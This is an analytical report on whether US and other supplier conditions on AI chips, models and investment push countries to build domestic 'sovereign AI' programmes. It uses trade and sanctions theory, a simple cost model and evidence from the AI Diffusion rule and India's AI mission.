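# Do foreign AI safety conditions lead countries to build their own AI programmes?

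## What conditions are attached to foreign AI, and what counts as a defensive response?

Most countries that use advanced artificial intelligence import at least part of it. A handful of companies, most of them American, design the chips, run the largest computing centres and train the leading models, and their home governments can decide who may buy. Supply increasingly comes with conditions, such as requiring the buyer to check its customers, open a data centre to inspectors or keep out Chinese equipment. Governments mostly defend these conditions on grounds of national security, and sometimes of safety. The effect on buyers is less clear. Some accept the conditions and keep buying, but according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, many countries that develop AI are hedging against the possibility that the United States will change the rules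 or restrict access.

A condition is a term that a state must meet to get or keep goods, market access, membership or money. The state or company that sets the term is the supplier, and the state that must meet it is the recipient. A domestic AI programme is state-backed work to build chips, computing centres or models under national control. Politicians often call the goal "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state can keep running and control without another state's permission. Analysts increasingly treat sovereignty as a spectrum, because a country can have substantial control over one part of the technology and none over another (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

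A country responds defensively when it starts or expands a domestic AI programme in order to depend less on a supplier that sets conditions. This motive is hard to identify because countries build AI for many reasons, and a new computing centre looks much the same whatever the reason for building it.

### The layers of AI and who controls them

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for AI, and factories in Taiwan make them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford study that found AI data centres in only 33 countries, running almost entirely on one maker's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip that falls under US export rules stays under them even after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

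Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. These figures are rough because more than half of the projects had no identified operator. The operator's nationality matters because both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, distinguishes between control of a computing centre by territory, by the owner's nationality and by the chip maker's nationality. A site in Malaysia that Amazon owns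 and fills with Nvidia chips would be Malaysian by territory but American by owner and chip maker.

A developer can keep a model, the trained program, on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which also lets it close a user's account. Or it can publish the model's trained parameters, called "weights", so that anyone with the necessary computers can run a copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) stresses that users can run and adapt such an open-weight model without continuing to depend on the provider. Most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, Meta's Llama appears in 14 of 25.

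Applications are the products people use, such as a translation service or a chatbot for a tax office. A local firm can build one, but the application is as dependent on foreign suppliers as the model it runs on. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, translates confidential documents with a tool adapted from Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch. Apertus is well behind the best foreign models, but that did not matter much for this job.

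Two countries can control different layers of the same data centre. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) where the Emirati company G42 owns the facility, Microsoft runs its own cloud service, and the US government licenses the chips. A national data centre therefore does not by itself free a country from foreign terms. CNAS found Nvidia chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects in its index.

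### Four channels

Chip exports have the most detailed rules. An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs such controls, extended them from chip shipments to rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies from China, Russia and some twenty other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign data centre that wants the chips must therefore show who its customers are and who owns those customers. If the operator later takes on a restricted customer above the limit, it needs a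 new authorisation for chips it has already installed.

Conditions can also apply to access to models. The US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced this control and has now removed it. Companies also set their own terms for anyone who uses their models.

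Access to a market or an alliance can also come with conditions. For example, a developer that wants European customers must comply with the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

The remaining channel is aid and finance, where the clearest case in AI is an investment. When Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement with input from the US and UAE governments. G42 agreed to obey US export law, tighten its security and, by Microsoft's account, screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. Breaches can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. The deal fits two channels because it later brought G42's data centre a supply of licensed chips.

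### Condition, denial and withdrawal

Denial means refusing to supply a product on any terms the recipient could meet. Until January 2026, China was roughly in that position with Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, because American officials reviewed export applications with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made access to the H200 conditional by replacing that presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that meet a list of requirements. The presumption of denial remained for faster chips.

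Withdrawal ends access that the supplier had already granted, as when the United States cut off two AI models in June 2026. A condition can be hard to distinguish from a withdrawal. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already sold computing power to restricted companies above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence or stop. The licence requirement is formally a condition, but it amounts to a delayed withdrawal for any operator whose application fails.

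### Safety and other aims

A safety condition is one whose stated aim is to prevent accidents with AI or its misuse. Security aims are close to this but separate: they concern theft, espionage and hostile armed forces. Rivalry aims are about staying ahead of another state, and commercial aims about sales or supply at home. Official texts run these together. The January 2026 rule on exports to China justifies all its requirements by national security, yet they do quite different work:

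| Requirement | Aim it most plainly serves |
|---|---|
| The buyer screens its users and blocks unauthorised remote access | Security, and partly safety |
| The sale breaks no existing ban on military uses or listed users | Security |
| China receives at most half as many units of a chip as US customers do | Rivalry |
| No American customer's order suffers a delay | Commercial |

The day after releasing the rule, the US government put a 25% tariff on imports of advanced chips meant for customers outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Biden-era rule also had mixed aims. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage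 in negotiations.

One way to classify a term is by whom it excludes. A check that stops anyone planning a cyberattack is aimed at misuse. The November 2026 rule depends mainly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, which suggests that the motive is rivalry and security. However, it exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and that exemption is based on use. By this measure, few of the American terms are strictly safety conditions. They mix safety with other aims, so evidence of how countries react to them does not show how countries react to safety conditions alone. A government that objects may be objecting to the part that has nothing to do with safety.

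### What a recipient can do

One response to these conditions is to comply, as the UAE company G42 did when it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms. According to Chavez, these steps went beyond what G42's agreement with Microsoft required. Another response is to bargain. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE made broad security commitments and left the details open, while a preliminary agreement reportedly provided for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's newest chips a year.

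Private smugglers carry out most evasion. Gomes cites a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025. Evasion becomes a state's response when the state tolerates it, and the United States has begun to treat it that way. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the measures the United States may take against such countries.

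Some recipients change supplier, at least for one layer. Kazakhstan built its national model with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), though CNAS does not attribute that choice to an American condition. Others hedge by keeping foreign access while building or buying a fallback. Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba to keep the option of leaving either one, according to Huynh's *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (2026). This exposes Malaysia to both American and Chinese law.

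Exit means that the state gives up the foreign supply entirely and relies on its own or another supplier's. This is barely an option for computing centres at present. CNAS finds it hard to envision a national computing centre project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

A response counts as defensive only if a country builds its own AI at home because of a foreign supplier's terms. Malaysia's second cloud provider is a hedge but not a defensive response, because foreigners built it. A national model that a government built because of those terms and kept in reserve would be both.

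### How to tell whether a condition caused a programme

Judging whether a response is defensive requires estimating what the recipient would have done without the condition, which depends on the access it would otherwise have had. In January 2026, China would otherwise have had hardly any H200 chips, so allowing conditional sales loosened supply. In November 2026, Malaysia would otherwise have had chips without a licence, so a similar-looking set of checks tightened supply. One would therefore not expect the two countries to react alike.

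Timing is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence on this question. The CNAS index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments added 92 of these in the twelve months to June 2026, or nearly two a week. At that rate, a new programme somewhere will follow any condition within days, whether or not the condition caused it. Richardson and colleagues found that data centre projects in general rose sharply in 2020, two years before the first American controls on AI chips, although their data are thinner for earlier years and may exaggerate the jump.

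Governments' stated reasons for building their own AI are better evidence when they are specific. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) identifies four main arguments that governments make for sovereign AI: security and continuity of critical systems, economic value with less dependence, fit with local language and law, and a stronger voice in international rules. It includes export controls as a motive under security. But most programmes offer several reasons at once. The technical report on A.X K1, a South Korean model built with government funding, mentions both relying less on foreign proprietary models and capturing Korean language and culture. Sellers have also encouraged governments to make the case for sovereign AI. Stanford HAI cites a February 2024 Reuters report in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that countries must build sovereign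 AI infrastructure, which Nvidia supplies. CNAS reports that more countries train models from scratch because they fear being cut off, but a government can fear losing access without objecting to any particular condition. The evidence would be stronger if a minister named the exact condition that made the difference, and stronger still if a cabinet paper never meant for the public did so.

Spending is stronger evidence of a response than a speech, but only if it is compared with what was already planned. CNAS warns that its published totals mix announced roadmaps, signed contracts and money already spent. A large total may therefore include no new commitments.

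The best available way to check whether a condition leads countries to build their own AI programmes is to compare them with unaffected countries. The November 2026 rule may allow this, because it requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but does not name others, such as the Philippines. If the five later expand their programmes more than similar countries do, the rule is a plausible cause, but it is far too early to tell. The United States also chose the five because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted through them to others, so they probably differed from their neighbours from the start.

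An invented case shows how much these checks can reduce an initial estimate. In 2024 the government of Norland plans a national computing centre for $400 million. In March 2026 its chip supplier demands the right to inspect Norland's data centres. In June the government announces a "sovereign" centre for $600 million, and the minister blames the inspections. Only $200 million of this is new, though a newspaper would report the full $600 million as a reaction because the timing and the minister's explanation both fit. Neighbouring Estmark had an identical plan and faced no new demand, but it also raised its budget that summer, to $550 million, because building costs had gone up. If Norland would have done the same without the inspections, they explain (600 − 400) − (550 − 400) = $50 million of the increase. Had Norland announced only $500 million, the same calculation would give minus $50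 million, and the inspection demand would seem to have reduced spending.

The calculation works only if the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a strong assumption when the comparison is with a single neighbour. It can also miss a real effect, because a government that expects a condition may start building its programme before the condition is imposed.

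## Why would a condition lead a state to build its own AI?

A condition places a burden on the recipient now, and it also shows that the supplier can attach terms and may attach more. If governments build because of the burden, only harsh conditions should lead to domestic AI programmes, but if they respond more to the supplier's control, a mild safety check could too. The main theories come from research on trade, finance and sanctions, and they differ in how much weight they give each factor.

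### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), he defined dependence broadly as whatever part of a country's well-being its trading partners could take away. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in AI supply chains, summarises how a large state can create such dependence on purpose by steering trade towards smaller partners, and then exploit it.

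Hirschman expected small countries to protect themselves. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) quotes his view that avoiding too large a share of trade with any one great power is an "elementary defensive principle". Following that principle means spreading purchases across countries. Producing at home is a different and usually more expensive remedy, though governments now pursue both. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, places today's drives for semiconductor self-sufficiency under what Hirschman called the "supply effect", the use of trade to build up stocks and shift business to reliable partners.

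Trade figures are a poor guide to dependence in this sense, which is about how well a country could find substitutes if the trade stopped. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that Hirschman and nearly everyone after him measured trade flows instead. In AI, the two can differ widely. A ministry that runs translation software on Nvidia chips, but could run it more slowly on older processors, depends on Nvidia less than its purchases suggest.

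### Chokepoints

Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of countries, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at networks in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections. One such hub is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. A state with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

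The state needs institutions that can give the hub orders, as well as authority over it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could cut others out of financial messaging, but that the United States had no comparable institutions for cutting others off from the internet. For AI chips it does have such an institution, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences.

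A rule that makes a data centre identify its customers can let the supplier's government see who uses AI abroad and how much, even if nobody ever loses access. A recipient might object to this "panopticon effect" more than to the paperwork.

Farrell and Newman expect states that fear such treatment to isolate themselves from the network, turn it against the stronger state or try to reshape it. They cite China, which appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. But they also stress that leaving is hard, because anyone who builds an alternative has to persuade many others to move at the same time. States therefore stay until staying does them more harm than good. American allies have so far mostly judged staying worthwhile. A change of mind among them would matter more than Russian or Chinese efforts, because European states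 control some important hubs and could credibly build others.

A market with many sellers has no chokepoint, which is why oil is hard to use as leverage. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) attributes exposure to concentration. Whoever controls a state's only foreign channel has power over that state, and using several channels prevents this but requires some duplication. A second supplier is therefore often the cheapest defence. A government has the strongest reason to build at home when no acceptable second supplier exists.

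Countries other than the one under pressure may also react. A commentary from Bocconi University argues that the 1935 sanctions on Italy failed to reverse its invasion of Ethiopia but prompted other potential targets to take countermeasures. If AI conditions work the same way, comparing a recipient with a neighbour that faces no conditions will understate their effect. In the invented example of Norland and Estmark, Estmark might have raised its budget partly because it saw what happened to Norland.

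### Expected conflict

Economic pain does not reliably produce concessions. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (1998) offers a reason, using a model in which a "sender" threatens to disrupt trade with a "target". Both weigh the immediate cost of a breakdown and how often they expect to clash in future. A target that expects many more disputes has more reason to refuse, because a concession would hand the sender an advantage it could use next time and give the target a reputation for backing down.

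The resulting paradox is that a sender is quick to threaten adversaries, who concede little, but reluctant to threaten friends, who concede much more when it does. If the target stands to lose far more than the sender, the model predicts significant concessions from a friend and moderate ones from an adversary. If the gap between their losses is small, it predicts only minor concessions from an adversary and no attempt to coerce a friend.

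Drezner (1999) tested this with statistics and case studies in *The Sanctions Paradox*. Iraq lost roughly half its pre-war national product to United Nations sanctions after 1990 but gave up no Kuwaiti territory until the coalition used force. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel until it froze new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused and lost the 1992 election, and its successor agreed. The Israeli case is closer to AI conditions because the United States was offering a benefit with conditions attached.

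A state can refuse a demand without building an alternative, and Drezner's cases suggest that building is less common than one might expect. When Russia put economic pressure on the other former Soviet states in the 1990s, several of them pushed for international institutions that would constrain Russia. The AI equivalent would be a treaty or contract that guarantees supply, rather than a national model.

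Drezner also found that pressure on adversaries is far more public than pressure on allies. The public learned only afterwards that Washington had pressed South Korea over its nuclear weapons plans in the 1970s, whereas the US dispute with North Korea in the 1990s played out in press releases. Any record of AI conditions drawn from news reports will probably overstate defiance, because quiet compliance gets little coverage.

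### A model of coercion and defence

Clayton and colleagues present a mathematical model of the recipient's choice, in which a dominant power, the "hegemon", controls an input that foreign firms want. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. Then the hegemon gives each foreign firm a non-negotiable choice between meeting a demand and losing the input. Finally, production takes place. The order matters because a government cannot build an alternative quickly after a cut-off, so it has to act beforehand.

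A firm accepts only if

*profit with access − cost of the demand ≥ profit without access.*

The hegemon can demand no more than access is worth to the firm, a limit economists call the participation constraint. Suppose a firm earns 100 with access and 60 without. The hegemon can demand up to 40, and in the model it demands all of it, which leaves the firm with 60. If the firm's government had built up a domestic alternative that raised the profit without access to 80, the hegemon could have demanded only 20, leaving the firm with 80. Since the firm ends up with what it would earn without access, its government does best by improving the domestic alternative.

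In the basic version of Clayton and colleagues' model, the best policy is an extreme one, which is to ban the hegemon's service and subsidise the domestic one. They assume that a domestic service improves as more domestic firms use it, so every purchase from the hegemon weakens the country's fallback. The hegemon will take all the gains from its own service anyway. The ideal subsidy is a share ξ/(1 + ξ) of the domestic service's price, where ξ measures how strongly wider use improves the service. With ξ = 0.25, the government pays a fifth of the price.

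In this model, the government would pay the same subsidy even if no hegemon existed, because the scale benefits alone justify it. It restricts foreign supply only because of the threat of coercion. Rules that push public bodies off foreign services would therefore be a clearer sign of a defensive response than money for a national computing centre.

Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that total separation is an artefact of the simple version of their model. In the general version, countries tend to move away from the hegemon's inputs, but a country's best defence is to do nothing if its own policy cannot shift prices or create scale benefits. AI probably has scale benefits, since training a model costs the same whether it serves a thousand users or a million, but a small country may have too few users to exploit them.

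A second result concerns market share. Let ω be the share of a country's foreign supply that the hegemon controls and σ the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily buyers swap one foreign supplier's product for another's. If the hegemon withdraws, the price of the whole foreign bundle rises by a factor of

*(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)).*

With σ = 2, a hegemon that controls 95% of supply can raise the price twentyfold by withdrawing. The factor is about 6.7 at 85% and 2 at 50%, so the first few percentage points of diversification remove most of the danger. On this reasoning, a country that buys nearly all its AI chips from one source would gain a lot from adding a modest alternative but little more from replacing the source completely.

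The hegemon in the model demands as much as its customers will bear. An AI safety condition requiring locks and user checks demands far less, and can even benefit the recipient, for instance by protecting its data centres from theft. The model is therefore a better guide to what governments fear a supplier may do in future than to the safety conditions themselves.

### Who gains at home

The discussion so far treats the state as a single decision-maker, but a condition also gives organisations inside the recipient country a new argument for public funding. A national chip designer, a local cloud company or a ministry of technology may have wanted public money for years. A foreign rule lets them present the same request as a matter of national security. The benefits of a programme go to a few organisations that will lobby hard for it, while taxpayers each pay a small part of the cost.

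Some concentrated interests also oppose a domestic programme. Banks, software firms and data centre operators that rely on foreign AI want to keep their access. Farrell and Newman expect a state's ability to resist pressure to depend partly on its autonomy from businesses that profit from the existing network. The outcome may depend on whether this group or the one favouring a domestic programme is larger when the condition is imposed. Once a programme has created a national champion, the balance shifts in the programme's favour, since the champion has money and a reason to spend it on politics. The economist Luigi Zingales made that argument about market power in general, and *Artificial Intelligence* applies it to concentrated control of AI inputs.

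Who receives the demand also matters. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger note in a separate paper that powers such as the United States and China put pressure on foreign firms as well as on governments. A company that faces a condition will usually consider its own profits and comply, without considering how its choice affects the country's dependence. Its government may then have no decision to make, or may intervene because it thinks the firm gave in too easily.

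A defensive programme should target the layer the condition applies to, so one way to detect lobbying is to compare the condition with what the programme buys. If the condition concerns chips, for example, a data centre full of the same chips mainly helps the company that builds it.

### Why good access discourages building

If a foreign product is good, cheap and available on acceptable terms, a domestic version has trouble finding customers. Clayton and colleagues argue that a hegemon may benefit from selling its exports cheaply, because they then fill foreign markets and discourage local production. They suggest this as a motive for China's subsidies to manufacturing. Once the importing country's industry is too small to be efficient, a threat to withhold supply becomes powerful.

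The supplier can also keep customers by limiting how much it takes. In the basic model, if the hegemon commits to taking only a small fixed share of the gains from access, instead of everything above the fallback, recipients no longer need to ban its service. Both sides then end up better off than under full separation. But the commitment has to be believable. The review *International Economic Sanctions* (2025) similarly names a credible promise of relief if the target complies as one of three things that sanctions need to work.

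Without self-restraint, defence can spread. When one country leaves a service that benefits from global scale, the service becomes less useful to everyone else, making it easier for the next country to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop" and show that it can leave every country worse off than if none had coerced others or defended itself.

Good access also increases what a country would lose if it were cut off, so a government that was content to buy for ten years may be more alarmed by a new condition than one that never relied on the supplier. A supplier that wants to prevent foreign AI programmes would therefore do better to announce its terms at the start than to add them once customers depend on it.

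### A decision model

The invented figures below show how these forces combine. Each year, a state gets a benefit V from foreign AI and pays a cost c to meet the condition. The supplier withdraws access for the whole year with probability p. A domestic programme costs F a year and provides AI that would be worth D if the state had to rely on it. Without a programme, a state that loses access is left with Z, the value of older software, other suppliers and free models.

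The state can keep plain access, hedge by running a programme alongside it, or exit and use only the programme. The expected yearly values are:

- plain access: (1 − p)(V − c) + pZ
- hedging: (1 − p)(V − c) + pD − F
- exit: D − F

The first term is the same for plain access and hedging, since a hedging state still uses the better foreign product and bears the cost of the condition. Subtracting the value of plain access from that of hedging leaves p(D − Z) − F, so hedging is better when p(D − Z) > F. Like insurance, the programme costs F every year and is worth D − Z in a bad year.

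The payoff from exit minus the payoff from hedging is (1 − p)(D − V + c). Exit is better when c > V − D, that is, when the burden of the condition is greater than the foreign product's advantage over the domestic one.

Suppose V = 100, D = 60, Z = 10 and F = 15. Hedging is worthwhile when 50p > 15, or when p is above 0.30. Exit beats hedging when c is above 40. Exit must also beat plain access, and when p is below 0.30 this requires a heavier condition, with c above about 46 at p = 0.2 and above 55 if there is no risk of withdrawal.

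| Situation | Plain access | Hedging | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, light condition (p = 0.2, c = 5) | **78** | 73 | 45 |
| Low risk, heavy condition (p = 0.2, c = 45) | **46** | 41 | 45 |
| High risk, light condition (p = 0.4, c = 5) | 61 | **66** | 45 |
| High risk, heavy condition (p = 0.4, c = 45) | 37 | 42 | **45** |
| High risk, light condition, good free models (p = 0.4, c = 5, Z = 45) | **75** | 66 | 45 |

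The burden of the condition, c, does not appear in the test for hedging. A condition gives the recipient a reason to build a fallback only if it raises the perceived risk of a cut-off or is heavy enough to make exit attractive. Even a light condition can trigger a programme if the recipient reads it as a warning, which is the move from the first row of the table to the third. But if meeting the condition earns the recipient a firm promise of supply, p falls and the case for a programme weakens.

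Free open-weight models weaken the case for a domestic programme. If they raise Z to 45, the programme adds only 15 in a year of cut-off and costs 15 every year, so at best it breaks even, and only if withdrawal is certain. Adapting an open-weight model for 5 a year, with the same D of 60, would still be worthwhile if p is above one third. Good free models also help states that cannot build anything. Such a state would accept any condition costing less than 90 if Z is 10, but would refuse one costing more than 55 if Z is 45.

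How high Z is depends on the task. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60% as far as the leading American models, which reached 28.5. On a separate test of exploiting software flaws, it achieved the most serious result in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about twenty. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the closed models, which customers cannot normally do, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

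### What the model leaves out

Prestige is the simplest missing factor to add. If a national model brings status worth 9 a year, whatever happens to foreign access, the programme's net cost falls from 15 to 6 and hedging is worthwhile when p is above 0.12. If the status is worth 15 or more, the government builds even when the risk is zero, so no condition can have caused the programme, even if the minister blames one.

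Learning has a similar effect but takes time. A programme that looks wasteful in its first year may train engineers who make later versions better or cheaper, which would raise D or lower F. Progress abroad works against this. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If F had to double annually just to hold D at 60, the threshold for hedging would rise from 0.30 to 0.60 after one year and be out of reach after two.

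Military need can reverse the conclusion drawn from these figures. A supplier is most likely to cut off a state during a crisis, when AI is worth most to the state's armed forces. The model treats the chance of withdrawal and the damage from it as unrelated, so it undervalues a fallback for military use. It may overvalue one for civilian use, because it assumes a cut-off lasts a full year. A one-month interruption every year is equivalent to a p of only about 0.08.

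The largest omission is bargaining. The model holds c fixed, whereas in Clayton and colleagues' account the supplier raises its demands until the recipient is almost ready to leave. If the supplier did that here, with no risk of withdrawal, it could push c to 90 when the state had no programme, leaving the state with 10. If a programme were already running, the supplier could push c only to 40. The state would keep 60, or 45 after paying for the programme. The programme would therefore be worth 35 a year even if the state never relied on it. Whether a government expects demands to escalate in this way matters a great deal, and a single mild condition is weak evidence of whether they will.

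### Predictions to test

Greater technical and financial capacity should make a state more likely to respond by building its own AI, because it raises D or lowers F. If D were only 20 in the example, a programme would add at most 10 in a bad year and never repay its cost of 15. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) similarly concludes from cases of refused nuclear, space and computing technology that states with strong research and enough money tend to develop their own version, while others usually look for different suppliers or partners. However, most of these cases involve denial, which gives a state a much stronger reason to build than a condition does.

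If a state can turn to other suppliers, it should be more likely to switch and less likely to build its own AI. Drezner's lecture slides at MIT list the absence of "black knights", outsiders that come to a target's aid, among the conditions for successful sanctions. A supplier that plays this role makes a condition easier to refuse, but it also makes a domestic programme less necessary.

Trust in the supplier should lower p. Countries with binding supply guarantees should build less of their own AI than similar countries without them, even if the conditions they face are just as strict. A sudden withdrawal of access should have a larger effect than a new condition that is equally burdensome. The withdrawal should also affect countries that lost nothing, if they now think their own access is less secure.

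More intrusive terms should lead to exit only when they are very costly, and to hedging mainly when they make further control seem likely. Requiring locks raises c a little, whereas a device that lets the supplier switch off chips remotely could cost nothing to run and still raise p sharply. Recipients should therefore object more to terms that give the supplier a way to cut them off or watch them than to equally expensive terms that do not. Broad terms should lead to more building than narrow ones, since Goswami finds that wide restrictions create strong incentives to develop substitutes.

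States that expect conflict with a supplier should be more likely to refuse its conditions and to build their own AI. Expecting conflict differs from distrust, although the two often go together. An ally may expect no conflict with Washington and still doubt that American policy will survive the next election. Drezner would predict that such an ally concedes when pressed, and the decision model would predict that it hedges if p is high enough. Both predictions can be right. Friendly countries would then accept the supplier's terms while funding a fallback, and China, which expects conflict, would come closest to exit.

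## How have countries responded to conditions on AI chips?

If the predictions above are right, friendly countries should accept a supplier's terms and pay for a fallback at the same time. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 is only a partial test, because a new administration dropped it after four months. The rule let eighteen American allies buy advanced chips almost without restriction and set new conditions for most other countries, including India and many NATO members. The UAE and Saudi Arabia provide a longer record, because they have needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023.

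### How the AI Diffusion rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Buyers in eighteen allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, needed no licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under a near-total ban. All other countries fell into a middle tier.

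The licensing rules for middle-tier buyers depended on the size of the order. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of orders needed no licence because they were for no more than about 1,700 advanced chips. Larger buyers could get ordinary licences until their country had received about 50,000 chips from 2025 to 2027. A government that signed a technology security agreement with Washington could double that cap.

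The caps counted computing power, so better chips used them up faster. A chip's score was the number of operations it could do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handled. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the national cap of 790 million points was enough for about 50,000 H100s. A country that bought only the newest chips would have got far fewer, around 16,500 according to an estimate by the Swiss group CH++ cited by Swissinfo.

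Anyone who wanted more chips had to take the trusted data-centre route. An approved company from the middle tier could install the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, without using up the national cap. But it could qualify only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose its status if either government ended that arrangement. The bureau also set these limits about a year behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need, so even a middle-tier company that met every condition would have been one generation behind. The rule in effect denied these companies the computing power for the most advanced models.

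This route had demanding requirements. A company had to meet FedRAMP High, a strict American security standard for cloud services, and either keep guards on patrol around the clock or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It had to report its chips twice a year, provide a customer list when it applied, and show that it could detect chips leaving the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. It also had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from China. The bureau wanted to see where chips were and who was using them, the kind of oversight Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect".

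The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights abroad, and officials would by default refuse licences for destinations outside the allied countries. Companies based in allied countries could still store weights elsewhere under strict security. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) notes that no model at the time was large enough to be covered.

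| Term in the rule | Main aim |
|---|---|
| Licence for the weights of advanced closed models | Preventing theft and misuse |
| No use of the chips for repression or unlawful surveillance | Preventing misuse |
| Guards, cybersecurity standards and chip counts | Preventing theft and smuggling |
| No reliance on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment | Excluding China |
| American cloud companies on the trusted route keep at least half their AI computing power at home | Keeping the American lead |

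The control on weights comes closest to a safety condition. The bureau argued that anyone who stole the weights could more easily remove a model's safeguards and use it to help make weapons or attack computer networks. None of the data-centre duties required a company to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security told officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Countries in the middle tier therefore reacted to the prospect of conditions that they never had to meet.

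### India

The timing suggests a defensive response most strongly in India. On 30 January 2025, seventeen days after the White House released the rule, the Indian government announced more than 18,000 AI chips for shared use and invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). By the end of May, the shared pool had passed 34,000 chips and the government had chosen three more start-ups to build models (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025).

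But India started its programme before the rule appeared. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and building Indian models was already one of its aims, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment*. In January 2025 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the government had started selecting chip suppliers the previous August and had just finished, according to Daily Excelsior. The first 18,000 chips therefore came from a tender that began five months before the rule.

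The mission's approved budget also did not rise in response to the rule. In November 2026, Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* still gave the original figure, although the pool had grown to more than 45,000 chips against a first target of 10,000.

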